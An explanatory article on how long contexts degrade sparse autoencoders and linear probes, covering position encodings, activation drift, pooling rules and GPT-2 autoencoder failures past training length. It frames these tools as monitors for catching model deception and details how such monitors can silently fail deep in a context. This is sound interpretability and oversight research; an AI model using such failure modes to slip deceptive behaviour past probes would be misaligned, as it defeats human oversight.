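# How long contexts affect sparse autoencoder features and linear probes in language models

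## The tools, the lengths involved and the ways they can fail

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and linear probes are two tools for detecting concepts in activations, such as whether the text is in French, whether a line of code has a security hole, or whether a statement is false. Researchers hope to use these tools to debug models and to catch behaviour, such as deception, that may not show in a model's output.

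SAEs and linear probes are both trained on examples that are usually short. An SAE trained on 1,024-token excerpts might be applied to a 60,000-token coding session, where its output at the last token indicates "insecure code". That output has the same form as it would on a short prompt, with no error message. Whether it is still right depends on how closely activations that far into a text resemble the ones the SAE was trained on.

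### What the tools compute

Most of the tools in question read the *residual stream*, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. For one token at layer $\ell$,

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the only route by which context gets in. At token 60,000 it can draw on 59,999 earlier tokens, and in a 1,024-token excerpt on 1,023 at most.

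Models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has coordinates, which forces the concepts to share coordinates as overlapping directions. An SAE tries to untangle them. It is a small network with an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ that is nearly all zeros, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

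Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one *feature* on this token, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 features on the 4,096-dimensional activations of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, with roughly 50 features active per token.

The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity, and its form matters for long contexts. Early SAEs zeroed negative values and were trained with a penalty on total feature strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes anything below it. The number of active features stays at $k$ under TopK whatever the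 input, but it can rise or fall under JumpReLU, so a change in it can signal unusual input. He and colleagues trained with TopK, then replaced it with a threshold set so that $k$ features are active on average over the training text.

A toy sparse autoencoder takes two-dimensional activations and has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's score is its dot product with the activation, and the autoencoder keeps only the highest score. For the activation (2, 4), the scores are 2, 4 and 4.4, so it keeps the third. The decoder then returns 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), which is close to the original activation but not equal to it.

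A *linear probe* is simpler and needs labels. Someone collects activations from texts with and without a property, then fits one direction $w$ and one offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

is near 1 when the property is present and near 0 when it is absent. With $w$ = (0.5, 0.5) and $b$ = −2, the activation (2, 4) gets a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. A *frozen* probe is one that researchers train in one setting and apply unchanged in another. A *refitted* probe is one that they train afresh on activations from the new setting. Comparing the two is among the most useful experiments in this field.

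### How to measure whether an SAE works

Reconstruction error is the distance between an activation and its rebuilt version. In the toy case, the two coordinates are off by 0.64 and 0.48. The squares of these errors add up to 0.64 and average 0.32. In the literature, mean squared error (MSE) can refer to either the sum or the average.

Squared error is hard to interpret without a scale, so many papers report the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the toy case is (0, 2), that guess misses (2, 4) by a squared distance of 8, and the FVU is 0.64 / 8 = 0.08. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports FVUs of 0.125 and 0.148 at two layers of a public suite of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model. Definitions of FVU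 also vary. He et al. divide by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the average, which in the toy case gives 0.64 / 20 = 0.032. This makes values from different suites hard to compare, but one suite's values can still be compared across depths if the denominator does not change with depth.

*L0* is the average number of active features per token. If three tokens have 48, 50 and 55 active features, L0 is 51.

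*Delta loss* is the increase in a language model's loss when researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction in the middle of the computation. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise from 2.00 to 2.10 is a delta loss of 0.10, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 10%. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a delta loss of 0.162 on ordinary text and 0.090 when they applied the same SAE to the chat-tuned version of the model and to chat data. They warn against reading the smaller figure as a better fit, since the chat predictions may simply be less sensitive to disturbance. The same warning applies to comparisons between positions in a document, because models tend to predict later tokens more easily than early ones. Delta loss could therefore stay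 flat along a document even as the reconstruction gets worse.

SAEs are also imperfect on the kind of text they were trained on. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A fair test is therefore whether an SAE does worse on long contexts than on short text.

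### Three lengths

Three lengths are easy to confuse. The *training length of the tool* is the length of the longest sequence used to collect its training activations. The model's *context window* is the longest input the model is built to accept. The length in use is the length of the current conversation or document. A token's *depth in the context* is the number of tokens before it.

Llama Scope was trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens, the model's window is about 131,000 tokens, and the coding session is 60,000 tokens long. The session is about 59 times longer than anything in the SAE's training data, but it fills less than half of the window. The model's developers trained it to work at such lengths, so its activations there are presumably normal and any failure comes from the tool. Past the end of the window, the model itself may be malfunctioning, and a bad reading might accurately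 reflect that. Experiments beyond the window cannot easily distinguish a failing tool from a failing model, so they provide little evidence about a tool that is past only its own training length.

He and colleagues cut each document to its first 1,024 tokens and added a start marker before them, so their training data contained no activations from past the opening of a long document.

The table compares the training lengths of some public SAEs with the context windows of their models. Several of these lengths are hard to establish. Lieberum and colleagues computed their metrics for Gemma 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for Gemma 3, but neither team gives the training sequence length in the main text. McDougall and colleagues largely kept the earlier training method, so the two suites probably share a length, and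 1,024 is a fair guess. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise state 1,024 tokens for the evaluation of their SAEs on chat-tuned Qwen3 models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describe their training data, sparsity levels and filtering but give no sequence length. The omission matters because they suggest using their SAEs to study long chains of reasoning and to monitor models for deception. A smaller release, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, lists a context length of 512 tokens.

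| SAEs | Model | Training length of the tool (tokens) | Model's context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 SAEs | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | 64 | 1,024 for GPT-2 small; 8,192 or more for GPT-4 |
| Widely used GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 small | 128 | 1,024 |
| EleutherAI's Pythia SAEs | Pythia | 2,049 (least certain) | 2,048 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | not given in the main text; evaluation on 1,024 | 8,192 |
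| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | about 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | not given in the main text; evaluation on 1,024 | about 33,000 for the two smallest models; about 131,000 for the rest |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | not given in the training section | about 33,000 for Qwen3; about 262,000 for Qwen3.5 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 | not given in the training section; evaluation on 1,024 | about 33,000 |
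| *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* | Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | about 262,000 |

The Pythia figure equals the length of the packed sequences in Pythia's own training data. If the figure is right, those SAEs are the exception in covering their model's whole context window. Context windows have grown more than a hundredfold since GPT-2, while documented SAE training lengths have stayed at or below about two thousand tokens.

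### Why the training sequences are short

SAE developers have practical reasons for training on short excerpts, and the first is the amount of storage that activations require. In 32-bit precision, one activation of Gemma 2 9B takes about 14 kilobytes. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for most of their SAEs, which comes to about 100 tebibytes for a single site at a single layer, and they saved around 20 pebibytes in all. The same number of tokens from longer documents would take up just as much storage but be less varied. Eight billion tokens make up nearly 8 million excerpts of 1,024 tokens, or only 80,000 documents of 100,000 tokens.

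Activations from the same document tend to resemble one another, and SAEs train best on varied activations, so researchers shuffle activations from many documents before training. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in buckets of about a million activations. Such a bucket holds activations from almost a thousand short excerpts, but from only ten documents of 100,000 tokens, so every training batch drawn from it would cover at most ten documents. They suspect that perfect shuffling would improve their results little, but they did not check this systematically, and their guess concerns short excerpts.

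Running the model to produce the activations also takes more compute per token in long documents, because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. This averages about 512 comparisons per token in a 1,024-token excerpt and about 50,000 in a 100,000-token document, so attention takes nearly a hundred times as much compute for the same number of activations. The memory needed to store the earlier tokens' data grows as well.

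These are budget considerations, not evidence that short excerpts are good enough for a tool that someone will later use at token 60,000.

### Four causes of failure

If a probe or an SAE gives worse results deep in a context, at least four different things could be wrong, and they need different fixes.

One cause of failure on longer contexts is an *unfamiliar position signal*. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position directly to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on 128-token sequences is never trained on the vectors for positions 129 to 1,024. Without features for them, it may reconstruct them poorly. Most current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates vectors inside attention, so position reaches the residual stream only indirectly. One test is to run the same short passage twice, once numbered from the start and once with its position numbers shifted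 much higher. The text and context are identical, so if reconstruction error jumps in the shifted run, the position signal is enough to cause it.

A second possibility is *changed activation statistics*, where the concept keeps its direction but the activations differ in size or spread. The toy probe from before gives the activation (1.5, 2) a probability of 0.44, below the cutoff of 0.5. If activations deep in the context are 20% longer, the same content becomes (1.8, 2.4) and gets 0.52, which sets off the probe. In an SAE with thresholds, the same stretching pushes extra features over their thresholds and raises L0. He et al. saw a modest rise of this kind in Llama Scope at 8,192 tokens.

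How much a change in activation norm affects a tool depends on the tool's preprocessing. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to norm 1 before encoding it, which removes any such change. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope use one fixed scaling constant, which preserves it. Position can affect the norm at the start of a text. Deng and colleagues had to filter out activations with extreme norms, which in two of their models came mostly from the first token. The sign that a change in norm caused a probe to fail is that accuracy returns after rescaling the activations, or after adjusting only the probe's scale and offset while keeping its direction. The probe may also still rank positive examples above negative ones even though its cutoff is wrong.

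The third cause, *changed meaning*, is the most troublesome because the usual metrics can fail to detect it at all. For example, a probe for false statements might be used on a long role-play in which the assistant has agreed to argue that the earth is flat. After fifty turns, the probe's direction might separate statements that fit the role from those that don't, instead of separating true statements from false ones. This would be a form of *representation drift*, a change in how a model encodes the same content deeper into the context. An SAE could reconstruct such activations with normal FVU, L0 and delta loss, and the feature's label would still be wrong. Labels often rest on narrow evidence. For a sample of Llama Scope's features, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write each description from the 20 passages that activated the feature most. These passages came from short excerpts, so they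 are unlikely to include a use that arises only after 50,000 tokens of conversation.

Comparing frozen and refitted probes helps explain why a probe fails. Suppose the frozen probe fails and rescaling does not help. If a probe refitted at the same depth succeeds with a clearly different direction, the information is still there in another form. If the refitted probe fails too, the property may no longer be linearly readable at that depth, and the explanation may lie in the model. A refitted probe can also succeed by picking up some other cue in the new texts, so its success is weaker evidence unless the experimenters have ruled this out.

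The last cause is *pooling*, the step that combines the scores of all tokens into the single verdict a monitor usually needs for each prompt. Pooling can fail even if length doesn't change the activations. Suppose a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in 10,000, and the monitor flags a prompt if the probe fires on any token. If the errors are independent, the monitor flags about 10% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and 99.8% of harmless 60,000-token sessions. In practice errors cluster, so the real rates are lower, but they still rise with length. Averaging the scores can instead miss a short harmful passage, because tens of thousands of harmless tokens outweigh it. A pooling failure can be recognised by comparing the probe's accuracy on individual tokens at different depths. If the probe is as accurate on a token at depth 60,000 as on one at depth 500, and only the verdict on the whole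 session has got worse, the fix is a different pooling rule or cutoff, and retraining on deep activations won't help.

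## What position encodings predict for activations deep in a context

For each token, attention computes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, and this average doesn't depend on their order. Language models therefore need a *position encoding*, which marks each token's position. The choice of encoding largely determines whether position alone can make an activation at token 60,000 unlike those an SAE or probe was trained on.

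### Position in the residual stream or inside attention

GPT-2 and other older models add a learned position vector $p_t$ to each token's own vector $e_t$ before the first layer:

$$x_t^{(0)} = e_t + p_t$$

Anything that later reads the residual stream reads a sum that includes the position vector $p_t$. This design does not ensure that the vector for position 129 simply continues the pattern of the first 128, so a tool trained on 128-token excerpts could break down abruptly at position 129, as GPT-2 SAEs do.

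*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which works inside attention and adds nothing to the residual stream. Attention consists of many parallel *heads*. Each head turns every activation into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1. The head then returns the weighted average of the values.

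RoPE divides queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take one pair from the query at position $m$ and write it as a complex number $q$. Write the matching pair from the key at position $n$ as $k$. Rotation by an angle $m\theta$ is multiplication by $e^{im\theta}$, and the dot product of two pairs is the real part of one times the complex conjugate of the other:

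$$\text{Re}\left[(q\,e^{im\theta})(k\,e^{in\theta})^{*}\right] = \text{Re}\left[q\,k^{*}\,e^{i(m-n)\theta}\right]$$

The conjugate reverses the key's rotation, so the two rotations subtract and the only position information left is the distance $m-n$. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) write out the full score in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. For a head with 128 coordinates, it is a sum of 64 such terms, each with its own $\theta$.

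Suppose RoPE rotates a pair of coordinates by 30° per token, and both the query and the key start as (1, 0). At positions 5 and 3, they are rotated by 150° and 90°, so the angle between them is 60° and their dot product is 0.5. At positions 1,005 and 1,003, the angle and dot product are the same.

A head's output at token $m$ is $\sum_n \alpha_{mn} v_n$. RoPE does not rotate the values $v_n$, so the position numbers directly affect only the attention weights $\alpha_{mn}$. Position information therefore enters the residual stream only through attention outputs.

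Renumbering the tokens in a short passage can test for the effects of an unfamiliar position signal. Adding 50,000 to every position number is informative in models like GPT-2, provided they have learned vectors for such high positions. In a RoPE model, the same shift leaves every distance between tokens unchanged, so the activations are identical apart from rounding. Numbering the opening tokens from 0 and the rest from 50,000 does work with RoPE, because the gap creates long distances in a short text. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) describes numbering with gaps as a way to prepare models for long inputs by training on short ones, and it could also serve as a diagnostic.

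### Position gets into the residual stream anyway

RoPE models still carry some information about absolute position in their activations. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) attributes part of it to the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The softmax divides weight among ten tokens at the tenth position and among a thousand at the thousandth, so the weights differ even if the scores depend only on distance. The rest comes through the residual stream. The first token can attend only to itself, which gives it an unusual activation that later tokens can attend to.

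Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, measured how this information spreads. They ran about 32,000 texts through variants of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and averaged the activations at each position and layer. Averaging over so many texts cancels the content and leaves a *positional vector* $p_{\ell,t}$, so that each activation splits into a part for position and a part for content:

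$$x_{t}^{(\ell)} = p_{\ell,t} + c_{t}^{(\ell)}$$

After the first layer, only the first four or so tokens had distinctive positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the positional vectors were spread evenly over all positions. The vectors at later positions depended on those of the opening tokens. When the researchers replaced the positional vectors of the first four tokens in the RoPE model's attention with the average positional vector, the cosine similarity between the positional vectors after token 256 and the originals fell to 0.17. The model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, rose from 6.06 to over 1,000. The same replacement on tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.99 and the perplexity at 6.11.

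An SAE trained on the first 1,024 positions of such a model has therefore learned from only 1,024 positional vectors. Unlike in GPT-2, these vectors come from averaging over earlier tokens, so there is reason to expect the vector at position 1,025 to be close to the one at position 1,024. But these models were small and had a window of only 2,048 tokens, so results from them can't establish how far the vectors move over 100,000 tokens.

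### How fast the pairs turn

The 64 pairs of a 128-coordinate head turn at different speeds. Pair $i$, counting from 0 to 63, turns by $\theta_i = b^{-2i/128}$ radians per token, where $b$ is a constant called the *base*. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, describe each pair by its wavelength, the number of tokens it needs for a full turn:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_i} = 2\pi\, b^{2i/128}$$

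Pair 0 completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, whatever the base. With the original base of 10,000, pair 63 needs about 54,400 tokens to complete a turn. Over a 4,096-token training sequence, it covers 7.5% of a turn, or 27°, and 18 of the 64 pairs never complete one. With a base of 1,000,000, pair 63 needs about 5.06 million tokens.

| Base | Longest wavelength (tokens) | Pairs that never complete a turn in 1,024 tokens | In 4,096 | In 32,768 | In 131,072 |
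|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 54,400 | 28 | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5.06 million | 40 | 33 | 24 | 17 |

A pair that completes many turns during training passes through every angle, so greater distances bring no new ones. If a pair completes less than one turn, each distance in the training data has its own angle, and distances beyond the training length produce new angles. Peng and colleagues presume that a model can use such a pair to work out absolute position by taking the first token as a fixed reference.

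Models appear to use fast and slow pairs for different jobs. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemma 7B uses the fastest pairs to build attention patterns based on position, such as attention to the previous token. The model uses the slowest pairs most, and the paper suggests that these may carry meaning. With a base of 1,000,000, a distance of 60,000 tokens turns the slowest pair by only 4.3°, which multiplies a perfect match by 0.997. A head could therefore match content over that distance almost as well as over ten tokens.

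In a model that uses RoPE, any fading of attention with distance has to come from what that particular model learned. If attention faded strongly, an activation at token 60,000 would depend mostly on the last thousand tokens or so and would look much like one from a short excerpt, so SAEs and probes trained on short excerpts might still work there. Su and colleagues listed weaker dependence between distant tokens among RoPE's properties, but Chen and colleagues point out that the mathematical bound behind this claim can be too loose to mean much. *Round and Round We Go!* also argues that such fading is unlikely to be the main reason RoPE is useful. Golowich and colleagues find evidence that models which cope with unfamiliar lengths predict accurately from a small number of earlier tokens, but those tokens need not be nearby.

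### What fails past the window, and the repairs

When Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, on 4,096 tokens, its perplexity rose from 7.20 to over 1,000. At token 3,000, the model could not use even a fact at token 2,900, although it had seen distances of 100 tokens in training. This is a larger failure than one would expect if the model had only lost access to the opening of the text.

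"Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation" argues that a sum of 64 sines and cosines is flexible enough to give moderate attention scores over the trained distances but extreme ones beyond them. In its test, curves fitted to random points between −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048 could exceed 8,000 at longer distances. Because the softmax divides a fixed total weight among all tokens, a single enormous score at an untrained distance leaves almost no weight for a fact 100 tokens back.

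Chen and colleagues proposed a repair called *position interpolation*, which shrinks the position numbers to fit the old range. To extend a window from $L$ to $L'$, it replaces position $m$ with $mL/L'$. For an extension from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and neighbouring tokens end up a quarter of a step apart. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens was below 20 before any further training. After 1,000 steps of training, a LLaMA 7B extended to 32,768 tokens reached a perplexity of 6.77 at full length. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of training on longer text extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

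Interpolation makes the fast pairs less useful for telling neighbouring tokens apart. Pair 0 normally turns 57° from one token to the next, but after a sixteenfold extension it turns only 3.6°. Raising the base avoids this, because it leaves pair 0 unchanged and slows the slowest pairs most. Code Llama, a coding model from 2023, uses a base of 1,000,000. However, developers have to find a good base by trial and error.

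YaRN interpolates each coordinate pair by an amount that depends on how many turns the pair completes in the original window. With Peng and colleagues' settings for Llama models, pairs that complete more than 32 turns are unchanged, pairs that complete less than one turn are fully interpolated, and the rest are partly interpolated. For a 4,096-token window, base 10,000 and 128 coordinates per head, 21 pairs are unchanged, 25 are partly interpolated and 18 are fully interpolated. YaRN also makes attention more concentrated by multiplying all attention scores by a constant, which is slightly above 1 for small extensions and about 1.8 for a 32-fold one. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 from 4,096 to about 128,000 tokens with 600 training steps.

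Developers still use these methods, which date from 2023. Leading models in 2026 have windows of about a million tokens, but going far beyond a model's training length remains difficult. In *Recursive Sparse Attention*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of Qwen3-4B on sequences of 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks scored out of 100. Dual chunk attention (DCA), one of the methods they tested, splits the text into chunks and reassigns positions so that no distance between tokens exceeds the trained range. Their own method, RecSA, also keeps distances in range. It arranges earlier tokens in a tree of summaries and selects the relevant branches.

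| Method | 32K tokens | 131K | 262K | 524K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention with YaRN | 94.5 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Full attention with DCA | 94.6 | 78.5 | 68.4 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| RecSA | 94.7 | 83.3 | 75.9 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 49.3 |

The scores at a million tokens come from 16 samples per task, but the drop under DCA is far too large to be noise, and it occurs even though DCA keeps all distances in the familiar range. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that kept distances in range and attended to as few entries as RecSA did, and it scored only 36.8 at a million tokens. So neither unfamiliar distances nor the number of attended tokens explains the whole loss. A probe may therefore fail on long contexts because the model itself performs poorly there, even after the position encoding is repaired.

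### Gemma 3 and layers with a short reach

In many recent models, only some layers can attend to the whole text. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with five *local* layers for every *global* one. A token can attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens in a local layer, but to everything before it in a global layer. The base is 10,000 in local layers and 1,000,000 in global layers. Google DeepMind first trained the models on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended the window of all but the smallest to 128,000 tokens by a form of position interpolation with a factor of 8. This maps position 131,072 to 16,384, well inside the range of the earlier training. Perplexity remains good up to 128,000 tokens but worsens quickly beyond that.

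A local layer never attends over distances longer than those in a 1,024-token excerpt. Local layers that follow a global layer can still use information from further back, because the global layer has added it to the residual stream they read. But Gemma 3 starts with five local layers, and each lets information travel at most 1,023 tokens further. Before the sixth layer, an activation at token 60,000 can therefore depend on at most about 5,100 earlier tokens, and the model cannot distinguish token 60,000 from token 10,000 by position. Dong and colleagues saw this pattern in a TinyLlama variant with a 512-token reach. The number of distinct positional vectors grew by 512 with each layer, and all tokens beyond that range shared the same vector.

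An SAE on one of Gemma 3's first five layers should therefore perform equally well on comparable text 10,000 and 100,000 tokens into a context. Any effect of position beyond about 5,100 tokens should first appear at the sixth layer.

The same design could also make activations change abruptly after the first 1,024 tokens, even though Gemma 3 uses RoPE. Local layers can attend to the first token only from the first 1,024 positions, and in the TinyLlama experiments positional information depended on the opening tokens. If McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on 1,024-token excerpts, as seems likely, the training data included no activations from later positions. Gemma 3 itself was trained extensively on longer texts, so the change would harm the SAEs' performance rather than the model's.

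### Attention spread over more tokens

Within the window, depth can also alter activations simply because there are more earlier tokens to attend to. Suppose one earlier token is relevant and its score is 8 higher than that of every other token, which are all equal. Among $N$ tokens its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + N - 1}$$

The relevant token's share of the attention weight falls from 74% at $N$ = 1,024 to 4.7% at $N$ = 60,000. The head's output was mostly the relevant token's value and is now mostly an average of irrelevant values, although no score has changed. To keep 74% of the weight at 60,000 tokens, the relevant token would need a score advantage of about 12.1.

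Spreading attention over more tokens would also shrink the head's output. If a head spreads its weight evenly over $N$ independent value vectors of length 1 with mean zero, its output has a typical length of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.031 for 1,024 tokens and 0.004 for 60,000. A probe for a property that depends on a distant fact would get a weaker signal, and an SAE feature with a threshold might not activate.

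Developers can counteract this spreading. YaRN's multiplier for a 32-fold extension would raise a score advantage of 8 to about 14.5, so the relevant token would keep 97% of the attention weight at 60,000 tokens. A model trained on long sequences can also learn to produce larger score differences. The arithmetic shows that spreading can matter, but whether it does in a given head depends on that head's scores.

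Attention heads in many models give a large share of their weight to the first few tokens, which are called *attention sinks*. When Dong and colleagues removed the positional vectors from queries and keys, the attention scores between these tokens and the others dropped sharply, which suggests that sinks arise from position more than from content. Sink tokens also tend to have unusually large activations, which can skew average reconstruction errors.

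A sink adds a nearly fixed contribution to every later token's activation. If the sink's score is 8 above the rest, as in the earlier example, its weight falls from 74% to 4.7% between 1,024 and 60,000 tokens, and most of that contribution disappears. If its score is 16 above the rest, its weight falls only from 99.99% to 99.3%, and the activation barely changes. A strong sink can therefore protect a probe or autoencoder from the effects of depth, while a weak one would let activations shift steadily along one direction as depth increases.

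### Extending the window changes short texts too

A tool's training data can go out of date even when the inputs are short. Developers often extend a model's window after most of its training, by applying one of the repairs above and then training briefly on long text. In *LongReD*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this changes activations on text that fits in the original window. They took Llama-3-8B, which has a window of 8,192 tokens, raised its base and trained it on a billion tokens of long text. They also tested a public version of the chat-tuned model with a window of 262,000 tokens. They ran the original and extended versions on the same 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens and computed the average cosine similarity between matching activations.

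| Extended window (tokens) | New base | Similarity after changing the base only | Similarity after training on long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 20 million | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 128,000 | 100 million | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 262,000 | 280 million | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Training on long text brought the activations closer to the originals but did not fully restore them. For vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.95 means a squared difference of 10% of the squared length, and 0.91 means 18%. These percentages are roughly equal to the FVUs that Li reports for SAEs on Pythia-70M. The comparison is loose because definitions of FVU vary and activations often share a large component that raises their cosine similarity. The cosine similarities also don't show how the activations changed. If they all shifted by the same vector, a probe would need only a new offset, but if the probe's direction rotated,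 it would need retraining.

Extended models whose activations stayed closer to the original model's kept more of their scores on MMLU, which consists mainly of short questions. To reduce the loss in performance, Dong and colleagues added a training objective that pulls the extended model's activations on short texts towards the original's. For an extension to 32,000 tokens, this raised the average score on short-text benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.9, close to the original's 55.2.

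The model scored 85.0 on RULER when this objective used texts of 1,024 tokens, but only 75.5 when it used texts of 8,192 tokens. The paper's tentative explanation is that the longer texts destroyed positional information in the activations that the model needs for long inputs. If so, no context extension method could keep all activations as they were, and a tool trained before the extension would always be somewhat out of date.

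This is a limited worry for most public SAEs, because researchers train them on the released model, after its developers have extended its context window. It matters when users extend the window themselves, as they can with Qwen3-4B by applying YaRN without any training. The closest available guide to the effect is the similarity after changing only the base, which was between 0.76 and 0.92, although YaRN alters the pairs more selectively. A fixed YaRN setting also applies to short prompts, so switching it on could make a probe worse even at token 500. Peng and colleagues describe a dynamic version that would avoid this by leaving the encoding unchanged until the text exceeds the original window.

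### Predictions for SAEs and probes

If a RoPE model has only global attention layers and is used within its context window, a sparse autoencoder or probe should not, in theory, fail suddenly at the context length it was trained on. Its performance should change gradually with position in the context, if at all. A sharp break would be more likely at the end of the model's window, where rotation angles appear that the model wasn't trained on, or at the reach of the local layers in a model that mixes local and global layers, such as Gemma 3.

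A gradual drift in the positional vector should affect a probe mainly through its offset. With an activation split into position and content, the probe's score before the final squashing to a probability is

$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot p_t + w \cdot c + b$$

The toy probe, with $w$ = (0.5, 0.5), gives the activation (1.5, 2) a score of −0.25, just below the cutoff of 0. If the positional vector $p_t$ moves by (0.4, 0.2) over 50,000 tokens, the score rises to 0.05 and the probability to 0.51, so the probe wrongly flags the text. It would still rank texts at the same depth correctly, because $w \cdot p_t$ is the same for all of them. Subtracting the average activation at each depth and adding back the average from the probe's training data would fix the error. If that works, positional drift was very probably the cause.

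The same drift in $p_t$ would make SAE features whose directions overlap with it stronger or weaker deeper in the context, regardless of content. Any part of the drift that the dictionary cannot express would add to the reconstruction error. L0 could rise or fall if the SAE uses a threshold to select active features. Under TopK, features that track position could displace ones that track content.

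The size of these effects depends on how strongly a model's heads concentrate their attention, how dominant its attention sinks are, and how much attention contributes to the residual stream compared with the token's own vector and the MLPs. These factors differ between models and layers, so the size can't be predicted from the position encoding alone.

Position encodings also have no bearing on whether a direction keeps its meaning. In the flat-earth role-play, agreeing to play a role might change how the model represents true and false statements, whether 400 or 40,000 tokens later. Comparing short prompts with long conversations changes both the depth and the content, so it does not show which caused a failure. Placing the same conversation after different amounts of unrelated text varies the depth while keeping the conversation the same.

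## Autoencoders on GPT-2 past their training length

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, gives the clearest example of SAEs failing on text longer than their training sequences, and the one whose cause researchers understand best. In early 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of the model's residual stream. Neuronpedia's configuration page for the first of them, *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb*, lists 24,576 features, a training length of 128 tokens, and text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages.

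Current models no longer add learned position vectors to the residual stream, so these results are mostly of historical interest. They are still useful because GPT-2's first layer is simple enough to show what goes wrong inside an SAE when part of its input differs from its training data.

### A discrepancy over prompt length

The problem came to light when Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested Bloom's SAEs and got much worse results than Bloom had reported. The two first looked for a bug in the code. Logan Riggs then worked out that Bloom had measured reconstruction on 128-token prompts, while Marks had used prompts of any length. When Marks cut his prompts to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results.

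Marks's own SAEs, on a model with rotary position encoding, did not fail this way. He guessed that the reason was the position encoding, or his training on sequences of varying length, up to 128 tokens, with shorter ones padded on the left, or both. Another commenter blamed the combination of learned position vectors and short training sequences, and expected that changing either would prevent the failure. Marks also suggested that developers report results both at the training length and on text of arbitrary length, since anyone who applied Bloom's SAEs to ordinary documents would soon encounter the problem.

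### Error by position and layer

In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) measured the failure at each token position. They ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in sequences of 1,024, reconstructed the activations with each layer's SAE, and recorded the mean squared error, L0, total feature strength and delta loss.

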